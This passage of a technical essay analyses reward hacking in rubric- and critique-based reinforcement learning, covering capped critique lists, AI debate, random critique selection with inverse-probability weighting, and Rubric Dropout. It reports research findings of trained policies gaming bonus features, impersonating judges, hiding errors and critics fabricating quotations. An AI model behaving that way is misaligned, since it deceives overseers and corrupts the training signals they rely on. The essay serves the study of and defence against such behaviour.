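In most training runs, nobody knows in advance what the score gets wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by using a testbed with a deliberately planted flaw. One AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second checks for an irrelevant feature that adds 0.5 to the score. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format.

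The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The policy didn't exploit the bonus for blessing phrases in instruction following or the bonus for the format in health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available.

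Where exploitation occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478. The team compared these starting points with each feature's odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. In instruction following, exploitation began at step 116 for the planted words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). Higher ratios also went with earlier starts for health questions. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces whatever good answers have in common.

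For a capped list, this suggests that policies would learn to neglect hidden flaws much sooner than to plant conspicuous ones, because neglect doesn't require discovering a new behavior. A conspicuous flaw can improve the rating only when the list is already full, so early in training such flaws are likely to appear mostly in badly rated answers, much as self-praise did in the testbed. The testbed policy eventually learned to praise itself anyway, but its bonus for doing so was the same for every answer.

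Policies that exploited the planted features lost much of the improvement they would otherwise have made. On a strict instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7, a policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and policies trained with a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and between 36.1 and 44.4, with two of the three exploiting policies scoring slightly above the untrained model.

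The testbed probably overstates how fast training would exploit a cap. Wang and colleagues counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success, so a bonus of 0.5 was a very large incentive. The incentive from a hidden flaw is usually much smaller, and it competes with everything else the rating rewards.

### Whether the reward model fills in the missing penalty

Ratings made under a cap may still teach a policy to avoid hidden flaws, through the reward model. The critique of the path check ranks too low for raters to see on some functions, but they do see it on others that have fewer conspicuous flaws. The reward model learns from both sets of ratings and scores answers without seeing any critiques, so it may learn to penalize this kind of path check everywhere.

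Suppose raters see the critique for 40% of the functions that contain the flaw, and deduct the full 5 points each time they see it. For simplicity, assume that showing it never pushes another critique off the list. A reward model that gives the flaw the same penalty wherever it occurs will learn a penalty of about 2 points. Fixing a path check whose critique is hidden would then gain the policy 2 points instead of 0, the same as if raters noticed 40% of the flaw's severity unaided (λ = 0.4).

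But this penalty arises because the reward model fails to reproduce the ratings exactly. A more flexible reward model with more data could learn that the path check lowers the rating only in functions with few other flaws, and the penalty would disappear in functions with many flaws, where it is needed. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns how good behaviour looks to raters, including all their blind spots. However, "this flaw is bad" is a simpler rule than "this flaw is bad unless three others outrank it", and a neural network may keep the simpler rule even with plenty of data.

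Telling the learning algorithm exactly what raters saw can help correct for the blind spot, but Lang and colleagues show that the ratings may still not determine the correct values. In the log example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two possibilities. A learner could assign a very high value to suppression, fit the ratings perfectly and still train the assistant to hide its failures. In their simulations, a learner with a correct model of the rater found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the policy it learned still hid errors.

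Carry-over would also be weakest for the flaws where it is most needed. If raters almost never see critiques of a kind of flaw, because it is hard to explain or spread across many lines, the reward model has hardly any lowered ratings to learn from. It also has to recognize the flaw without a critic's help. Saunders and colleagues' results on discrimination give some hope that it can, and McAleese and colleagues' results give less.

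Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment partly tests whether training exploits what the rating leaves out. Both of its reward models had learned from many human judgements, and the judges must have caught some kinds of error in some answers and missed them in others. Training against these reward models still made the policy more convincing and barely more correct. But the judges had no critic, so the experiment can't show what happens when part of the data includes a critic's clear explanation of a flaw.

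Direct preference optimization has no reward model, but the policy could still generalize what it learns from one answer to another. Lang and colleagues' result about appearances also applies to this method.

A fairly cheap experiment could measure the carry-over directly. McAleese and colleagues' method of inserting bugs already produces pairs of programs that differ in a single flaw. A developer could collect two sets of ratings for the same answers, one with a capped list and one with the full list, and fit a reward model to each. Both reward models would then score new pairs in which the critique of the inserted bug falls below the cap:

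carry-over = (score gap under the capped reward model) / (score gap under the full-list reward model)

A value near 1 would mean that the reward model learns almost the full penalty from the capped ratings and that premise 4 fails for those flaws. A value near 0 would mean that the reward model has inherited the blind spot. This stage needs no policy training, which was a large part of the cost of the experiment McAleese and colleagues ruled out. An AI judge could replace the raters in a first attempt.

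The developer should measure carry-over separately for kinds of bug that the capped list never displayed, and again with several times as many ratings. If carry-over shrinks as the data grows, the protection came only from averaging. Finally, the developer should train a policy against the capped reward model and repeat the measurement on that policy's answers. If the penalty holds for ordinary programs but vanishes for these answers, training could exploit this too, and the developer would need ratings of the new answers to restore the penalty.

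## Whether showing only the worst flaw is enough

If a developer keeps collecting fresh ratings, a hidden flaw may not need a penalty carried over from other answers, because it can become the top-ranked flaw and be shown to raters. Premise 5 is that this doesn't happen, or not often enough.

### Working down a ranked list

Suppose an answer has five flaws, with severities 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and raters see only the worst three. Fixing a displayed flaw gains its severity minus that of the flaw that replaces it, so fixing the worst flaw always gains the most. Now suppose the policy fixes the worst flaw in every round of training and raters then score the new answer.

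| Round | Flaws at the start | Deduction | Gain from fixing the worst | True loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, fixing either of the two mildest flaws would have earned nothing, but by the fifth round the policy has fixed both.

Under a cap of one, the policy still fixes every flaw on the list, gaining 1 point per round, but a small penalty can outweigh such gains. If each repair also lost the answer 1.5 points, perhaps by making it longer, the policy would fix nothing under this cap. Under a cap of three, it would still fix four of the five flaws, as it would if raters saw the whole list.

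Progress stalls when flaws are equally severe. If raters see only the top three critiques, an answer with ten flaws of severity 2 loses 6 points, and it keeps losing 6 until the eighth flaw is fixed.

But a policy doesn't repair one answer step by step. It writes many answers with different flaws, and training favours whatever the better-rated ones have in common. Suppose each of the ten flaws turns up independently with the same probability. A given flaw then lowers the rating only in answers where fewer than k of the other nine are present, so on average

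penalty = severity × P(fewer than k of the other flaws are present)

With the full list on display, the penalty would equal the severity. The table gives the share of it that survives the cap.

| How often each flaw occurs | Cap of one | Cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of answers | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 20% | 13% | 74% |
| 5% | 63% | 99% |

Promotion therefore speeds up over time. As flaws become rarer, raters see a remaining one more often, which increases the pressure to remove it. But a policy that makes nearly every mistake in nearly every answer gets almost no initial pressure to improve. A cap of three should do little harm to a policy whose answers usually have a handful of flaws, and much more to a weak policy that writes long answers.

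### One decisive objection

Research on AI debate provides a separate argument that a very short list can be enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The agents make only a few short statements, although the full case for an answer may be a huge tree of points and counterpoints.

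"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither agent lists beaches or temperatures. If both choose the best reply at every turn, this single line of argument is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

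A more precise example is a claim about how many prime numbers there are below a million. An opponent who knows the total is wrong can show this by raising one objection at a time. They ask for the count in the lower half of the range, say which half contains the error, and repeat the process on that half. After about twenty halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

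Irving and colleagues also want the judge to treat refuting one argument as sufficient, even if the opponent made several. So when the question is whether an answer is right or wrong, a critic trained to find the most damaging flaw needs only one place on a capped list. If the critic points out the hole in the Python function's path check, the rater can reject the function without knowing about the variable name or the unclosed file. A policy trained against such a critic can win only with functions that have no decisive flaw.

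The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Given six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two agents who saw the whole image took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time when it only had to choose between the two claims, and 74.4% when it could pick any of the ten digits, as it had with the random pixels. So a judge shown only a small part of the image did better when opponents chose that part, at least on a question with one right answer.

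The argument is weaker for work that people grade on a scale. A reader may mark down an essay for forty small mistakes, none of which would be a reason to reject it. Irving and colleagues saw a similar problem with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece doesn't refute the others. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, dropped the related rule that a judge must vote against anyone caught in a lie. Its judges gave probabilities instead, so that they could express low confidence when a debate hadn't helped them.

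*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how badly a debate can fail when it is too short. In the model, the true answer depends on some number of facts, and each of two debaters may reveal N of them to a judge who can check them. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, debate always leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With one more fact, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and there are N + 1 switches. Neither debater can reveal them all alone, and both answers remain equally likely until the judge has seen every switch.

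In the same model, critics have the easier task in right-or-wrong cases. A debater has to show every switch to prove that all of them are on, but an opponent can refute that claim by showing one that is off. "This program has no serious bug" is a claim of this kind.

For evidence that adds up, Kovařík and Carey derive a limit on how much the judge can have missed. If each debater presents the strongest evidence first, nothing that remains can be stronger than the last piece shown. Applied to a list ranked by severity, this gives

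hidden loss ≤ (n − k) × wₖ

Suppose an answer has flaws of severity 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the top three are shown. Neither hidden flaw can be more severe than 3, so together they can add at most 6 points to the deduction, and they actually add 3. This limit is reassuring if the list is short or the last displayed flaw is trivial. But an answer with forty flaws of severity 1 would lose only 3 points, with the other 37 left out.

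### Training a policy against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests debate as a training method in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model being trained started slightly less accurate than the judge on these problems and soon overtook it, which imitates people supervising a more capable system.

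In the version with a critic, training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, wrote a critique of it, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

The critic's instructions were to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues, which in effect limited it to one error. Both roles kept learning during training.

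On held-out problems, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. As training continued, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed close to its peak with one. This stability is more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when to stop training.

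The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if verdicts are no better than chance. Without a critic, reliability declined steadily while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, reliability stayed stable for much longer, and the impersonation didn't appear.

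The evidence for the two-point gain is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran the training three times without a critic, four times with a critic, and once on true answers. They estimated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

For the argument about caps, the study shows that a single short objection can protect a training signal over many training steps, but it doesn't compare that objection with a full list. It also tests only the case that the debate argument favours, because the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Neither the judge's instructions nor the accuracy figure penalised a solution that skipped a necessary step but reached the right number.

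In a preliminary result, Kenton and colleagues used an existing model as the critic without training it, and the policy did no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. This matters for promotion, which brings up a hidden flaw only if the critic still recognizes flaws in a trained policy's answers. Those answers may differ greatly from the ones the critic learned on.

### Why the critiques had a word limit

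The researchers added the limit after preliminary runs went badly, not to save the judge's time. Without it, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the policy's accuracy collapsed. Some limit on what the judge read was therefore necessary to keep the training signal useful. A developer who removes a cap to expose hidden flaws could run into the same problem, especially if the critic's reward depends on how far ratings fall.

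Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry that the word limit might keep the critic from making substantive criticisms, and that the judge could then miss subtle flaws in the policy's solutions. The paper reports that runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, so the exact limit seems not to have mattered much within that range. But unlike a limit on the number of critiques, a word limit lets the critic raise any flaw it can explain briefly and disadvantages flaws that take a paragraph to explain, however serious they are.

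### Spurious critiques

Early in training, DeepMind's critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned it almost no reward. Some of its late critiques identified steps the policy had skipped. Others quibbled with the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

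A weaker judge made matters worse. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these fabrications. Letting the policy reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques but the policy's accuracy still improved. A policy can improve despite false critiques if the judge rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, because correct answers are then still more likely to be accepted.

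*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) found little of this behaviour in critics that hadn't been through such training. The study used existing models to label answers as correct or incorrect and did not train a policy on the labels. The answers were programs for coding contests and solutions to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One model wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed an incorrect answer rather than fabricated an objection to a correct one.

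The critics helped in three of the five model pairings. The judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, rose by 7 to 16 points compared with a judge who heard only from the model defending its own answer. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed.

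In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking answers itself. In one of them, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the judge worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Tufano and colleagues saw a similar narrowing of search in human code reviewers. A judge who behaves this way will rarely notice a flaw that the critic leaves out.

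Where critics did help, one critique was enough, since further rounds of argument left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. This is good evidence for a short display when the question has a right or wrong answer and the critic is strong, but it doesn't show what a policy learns from the resulting labels.

The two studies differ in tasks, models and instructions, so they can't show exactly why one critic produced more false critiques than the other. The most likely reason is the critic's reward. DeepMind's critic got a higher reward whenever the judge turned against the policy, whether or not the critique was true. Training for accuracy doesn't fully prevent false critiques, since CriticGPT also invented bugs, but it at least doesn't reward the critic for them.

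### When hidden flaws stay hidden

Lower-ranked critiques get promoted only if displayed places keep coming free. If m filler critiques always outrank the real ones, a cap of k leaves only k − m places for real flaws. With a cap of three and two filler critiques, the policy can still clear the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, but each repair gains only 1 point. With three filler critiques, raters never see a real flaw, and no repair earns anything. Complaints about the wording of a problem could become permanent filler, since the policy can't remove them by doing better mathematics. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar problem in debate, which they call distracting evidence. These are claims that look like serious problems and each take an opponent one or more turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

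Flaws that the policy can't fix keep lower-ranked flaws hidden in the same way. If it can't fix the three worst of the five flaws, raters will keep deducting 12 points and never see the other two. Under a severity ranking, the hidden flaws are no worse than the displayed ones. On a hard task, though, every answer may have more than k flaws that the policy can't fix, and there can be many more ranked below them.

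When rank doesn't follow severity, promotion can push training in the wrong direction. In the Python function, whose flaws have severities 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3 in rank order, no single repair raised the rating. Whether a policy overcomes this problem depends on how many flaws its answers usually contain. Suppose again that the flaws occur independently and equally often. The table shows how many points each flaw adds to the deduction on average. A negative number means that answers with the flaw get better ratings on average than answers without it.

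| Flaw | Severity | Each flaw in 50% of answers | Each flaw in 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, variable name | 1 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
| B, crash | 4 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| C, comment | 2 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| D, path check | 5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| E, unclosed file | 3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

At 50%, ratings put the most pressure on the path check, even though it ranks fourth, because many answers have few enough other flaws for it to be shown. Only the unclear variable name raises the rating, and only slightly. As the other flaws become rarer, it pushes fewer of them off the list and starts to lower the rating too, so training should remove every flaw on the list.

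At 90%, the three highest-ranked flaws all raise the rating, so training makes them more common. Once every answer has them, they fill all three places on the list, and the weak pressure on the path check and the unclosed file disappears. The critic, the cap and the ranking are the same in both cases. A developer could therefore show longer lists early in training, when answers have the most flaws, and shorten them as the answers improve.

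Promotion of lower-ranked flaws also requires new ratings. On the severity-ranked list, the mildest flaw first reaches the display in the third round, so a developer who collects ratings only twice never shows it to raters. With a single batch, raters see only the flaws that rank highly in the starting policy's answers, and the other flaws are penalized only if a reward model carries the penalty over to them.

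Showing raters only the top-ranked critique doesn't help if the critic never finds the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, discusses this problem in debate, where it is called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that the opponent can only guess which step is false, and so can't show the judge where to look.

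A cap does little harm if the critic finds the flaws that matter, ranks them roughly by severity, and, by the later rounds of rating, usually produces lists short enough to show in full. On right-or-wrong tasks, it also does little harm if the critic reliably puts one decisive flaw first. During training, a developer can track the share of answers whose list is longer than the cap. If that share falls towards zero, raters are seeing flaws that the cap would have hidden earlier. If it stays high while ratings improve, either the critic is padding its lists or the policy is leaving real flaws below the cap, and the developer can't tell which from the share alone.

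## Showing a random selection of critiques

When raters see only the top-ranked critiques of an answer, they all miss the same ones. A developer can instead choose the displayed critiques partly at random, so that raters sometimes see each critique on the full list. Raters can then learn of a low-ranked flaw before the policy has fixed the flaws ranked above it. They read no more than before, but the developer has to correct their scores for the critiques they didn't see.

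### Weighting by the chance of display

Let πᵢ be the chance that critique i appears, and let wᵢ be the points a rater takes off on seeing it. The developer divides each deduction by its chance of display and adds up the results:

estimated deduction = sum of wᵢ / πᵢ over the displayed critiques

A critique with a one-in-four chance of being shown counts four times when it appears and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. Since this holds for every critique, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the deduction for the full list. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, works only if every critique has some chance of being shown and the developer knows that chance.

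The Python function's five flaws have severities 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3 in rank order, so showing raters only the top three critiques gives a deduction of 7 instead of 15. If raters see three of the five at random, each critique has a 3/5 chance of being shown, so its severity is weighted by 5/3. The estimated deduction then ranges from 10 (when the flaws shown have severities 1, 2 and 3) to 20 (when they have severities 3, 4 and 5). It averages 15, with a standard deviation of about 2.9.

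Random selection also makes the incentives correct on average. Fixing the path check gains 5 points instead of nothing, and renaming the variable gains 1 point instead of losing 4. A conspicuous misspelling no longer pushes a worse flaw out of view, and moving a flaw down the ranking has no effect.

### The same problem in search engines

Search engines learn from users' clicks, but users can click only on results they see. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) calls this problem item selection bias. Users look less often at lower positions, so earlier methods divided each click by the chance that a user looked at that position. This doesn't help with results that never appear, because they get no clicks to weight. Oosterhuis and de Rijke instead divide by the chance that a user sees the result, averaged over the rankings the engine might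 display. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate if every relevant result has some chance of appearing in the top k and being seen.

The experiments used two public collections of search data, with an average of 24 and 125 results per query, and each run simulated 100 million clicks. The simulated users clicked on every relevant result they saw and on a tenth of the irrelevant ones. The search engine showed k results at a time, keeping its usual results in the first k − 1 places and filling the last place at random from the rest.

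With the new weights, the engine learned about as well from short lists as from complete ones, whatever the cap on length. With the older weights, it needed a cap above 50 on the larger collection to match the best ranking of the top five results, and it stopped improving after about 100,000 clicks. Randomizing the last place without accounting for it in the weights barely helped, except when there was only one place and every result had the same chance of filling it. The new method needed more clicks than learning from complete lists, which Oosterhuis and de Rijke attribute to extra variance.

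The same mathematics applies to critiques, and a developer who draws the critiques at random knows exactly how likely each one was to be shown. But raters may read the third critique less carefully than the first, so the weight should reflect the chance that a rater reads a critique as well as the chance that it is shown. Shuffling the displayed critiques would at least spread this effect evenly among them.

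The experiment tested only whether the engine could learn from partial feedback. The documents in its collections didn't change in response to the ranking, whereas a policy's answers would.

### Keeping the top places

A mixed display, like the one in the search experiment, keeps the top-ranked critiques and fills one place at random. In the Python function, raters always see the unclear variable name and the crash, which together take off 5 points. The third critique is one of the other three, with a weight of 3. The estimate is 11, 20 or 14, which again averages 15, but the standard deviation is higher, at about 3.7.

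The mixed display does worse here because the poor ranking guarantees the mildest flaw a place and leaves the worst one to chance. If the same severities were ranked from worst to mildest, the estimate would be 18, 15 or 12, and the standard deviation would fall to about 2.4. Selecting all three critiques at random gives a standard deviation of 2.9 under either ranking. A developer who trusts the critic's ranking should keep guaranteeing places to the top-ranked critiques, and a bad ranking would only reduce precision, because the weights keep the average correct.

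If the critic can estimate severity, the developer can make each critique's chance of display proportional to it. For the five flaws, the chances would be 20%, 80%, 40%, 100% and 60%. Every displayed critique would then count for 5 points after weighting, and the estimate would be 15 every time.

Real severity estimates are much less reliable. If the critic mistakes the path check for a quibble and gives it a 5% chance of display, the critique gets a weight of 20 and takes 100 points off the answer the one time in twenty that it is shown. The average is still right, but a few extreme ratings could dominate a training batch. Oosterhuis and de Rijke limited the size of the weights during training, a common remedy that reduces the noise but undercounts items that users rarely see. For critiques, giving every entry a minimum chance of display would also limit the weights, without the undercounting.

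Weighting the ratings cannot account for flaws that have no chance of being shown, either because the critic never mentions them or because a search like CriticGPT's drops them before the list is complete.

### The averaging trap

It might seem enough to show a random selection and use the ratings as they are. But when a list has more than k critiques, the average unweighted deduction is

k × (total severity / number of flaws)

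which is k times the average severity. For the Python function that is 3 × 15/5 = 9. A policy can lower the average severity by fixing a serious flaw, but also by adding a trivial one. With a sixth flaw of severity 1, the average deduction falls to 8 while the true loss rises to 16. With five such additions it falls to 6, and the true loss is 20.

The table shows how each change affects the rating on average.

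| Change to the function | Top three by rank | Three at random, unweighted | Three at random, weighted | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A, variable name (1) | −4 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix B, crash (4) | −1 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| Fix C, comment (2) | −3 | −0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Fix D, path check (5) | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fix E, unclosed file (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Add a trivial flaw (1) | 1 if it ranks in the top three, otherwise 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

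An unweighted random selection is better than the cap in one respect, since the path check earns the largest reward. But repairing a flaw that is milder than average still lowers the rating. It is also easier to raise the rating by adding a trivial flaw, because any trivial flaw will do, whereas under a cap it has to be conspicuous enough to rank near the top.

Researchers have seen a similar problem when training models on mathematics. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model judge each step of a solution, and one of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. They report that rewarding the share of correct steps led to "step inflation". If 8 of 10 steps are correct, adding ten easy correct steps raises the share from 80% to 90% without fixing the two wrong ones.

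Recovering the total removes this problem, but a policy can also game a total. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy trained on the sum of its scores for separate reasoning steps. It wrote more steps that were only thinking and fewer solution steps that might be wrong. A policy trained on a sum of deductions could likewise reduce its expected loss by attempting less, so the developer also has to reward completeness.

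A total also allows small gains to make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a summed rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Inverse-probability weights can recover the total that a full list would have given, but that total would still have this flaw.

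The weights also work only for totals. If one serious flaw should decide the rating, the developer needs the worst severity on the full list, which weighting single deductions doesn't give. When raters see a random three of the five flaws, the worst severity they see averages 4.5, because the path-check flaw is left out 40% of the time.

### When raters give only one score

So far, raters have given a separate deduction for each critique. In practice they often give one overall score, and the developer can't tell how much each critique lowered it. If the displayed critiques were selected purely at random, the developer could multiply the total deduction by n/k, where n is the number of critiques on the list and k is the number displayed. This is correct only if raters add up severities, and it also multiplies their deductions for flaws they noticed themselves. With a mixed display it doesn't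 work at all, because the random critique needs a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1.

Raters who form one overall impression may not add up the severities of the critiques. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, describe a robust finding that people judge a package of information by something like a weighted average, so adding a mildly good item to a very good one makes the package look worse. This can happen with penalties too. In one of their studies, people thought a $750 fine for littering was more severe than the same fine plus two hours of community service. If raters judge critiques this way, the averaging trap returns even when the list is complete.

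Whether raters add or average may depend on how the developer asks for ratings. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia report four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package alone but added when they compared two side by side. The translators in Kocmi and colleagues' study also scored segments roughly as if they were adding up errors, though marking each error before choosing a score may have encouraged them to count. Side-by-side ratings therefore seem safer.

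But random display has a new problem when raters compare answers, because a choice records only which answer won. Suppose answer X has one flaw of severity 10 and nine false critiques that raters dismiss, while answer Y has one flaw of severity 2. If raters see up to three critiques chosen at random from each list, the serious flaw in X appears 30% of the time, and raters prefer X the other 70%. A reward model trained on these choices would give X the higher reward, although its true loss is five times as large. The developer can't correct this afterwards, because the choices don't record how much better Y looked when the serious flaw was shown.

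The simplest solution is to have raters enter a deduction for each displayed critique, and another for anything else they notice. The developer can then weight only the deductions for the critiques. This takes more of the raters' time, but they already have to decide whether each critique is right. The reward model should then learn to predict the average weighted score, not which answer won.

### Rubric Dropout

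No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on randomly selected critiques. In the closest one, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, August 2026) randomly left out part of a rubric at each training step.

They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical and science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with almost 30 criteria on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt (16 here) and rewards each answer based on its score relative to the rest of the group.

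At each step, the researchers dropped a random fraction of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computed the reward from the rest. They scored all 16 answers on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher by being judged on easier ones. They made a new random selection each time the prompt came up.

To see whether the policy was really improving, they had two judges grade its answers every 20 steps, using questions from two other sources, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. One judge was GPT-4o mini, which also scored the answers during training. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much and was not used in training.

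Without dropout, the judges soon disagreed. In the medical run with the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A judge that is always too generous or too strict by the same amount couldn't produce this pattern, so Yang and colleagues interpret it as reward hacking. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the policy changes.

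The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Test and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
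| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores hardly differed with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Scores on the full training rubric stayed about the same. When the researchers extended the largest model's runs to two passes through the data, dropout kept its advantage.

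Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected, at every model size and in both subjects. For the largest model, the gains were greatest on demanding criteria, which in science required comparisons, limitations or the impact of a finding. Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote mostly templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

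On the medical task with the largest model, the stronger judge's average score depended on the fraction of criteria dropped. It was 28.7% with 20% dropped, 29.2% with 30%, 28.5% with 40% and 30.1% with 50%. With 60% dropped, it fell to 27.7%, slightly below the run without dropout. Yang and colleagues think the criteria remaining at 60% no longer covered every aspect of quality.

They also tried POW3R, which drops no criteria but gives more weight to those on which the 16 answers differ most. It did worse than the plain rubric, at 27.0%, and the training judge wrongly accepted more criteria. The researchers suggest that POW3R concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. But they used a simplified version, so this isn't quite a test of the published method. The result also isn't evidence against inverse-probability weighting, which restores each criterion's original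 influence instead of increasing the influence of some.

Random dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same thing. If three criteria all reward a clear structure, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, a method they call Block Dropout. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size.

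Some of these differences are too small to trust, because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the medical task with the 4-billion-parameter model, where the researchers ran both kinds of dropout twice. The reported 2.8-point advantage for Block Dropout comes from the later pair of runs, in which it scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout scored 23.1%. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout was ahead, 26.2% to 25.1%. The two runs of ordinary dropout used the same settings but differed by 3.1 points, and the later one was no better than the run without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are about twice that difference and more convincing.

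### How far the result carries over to critiques

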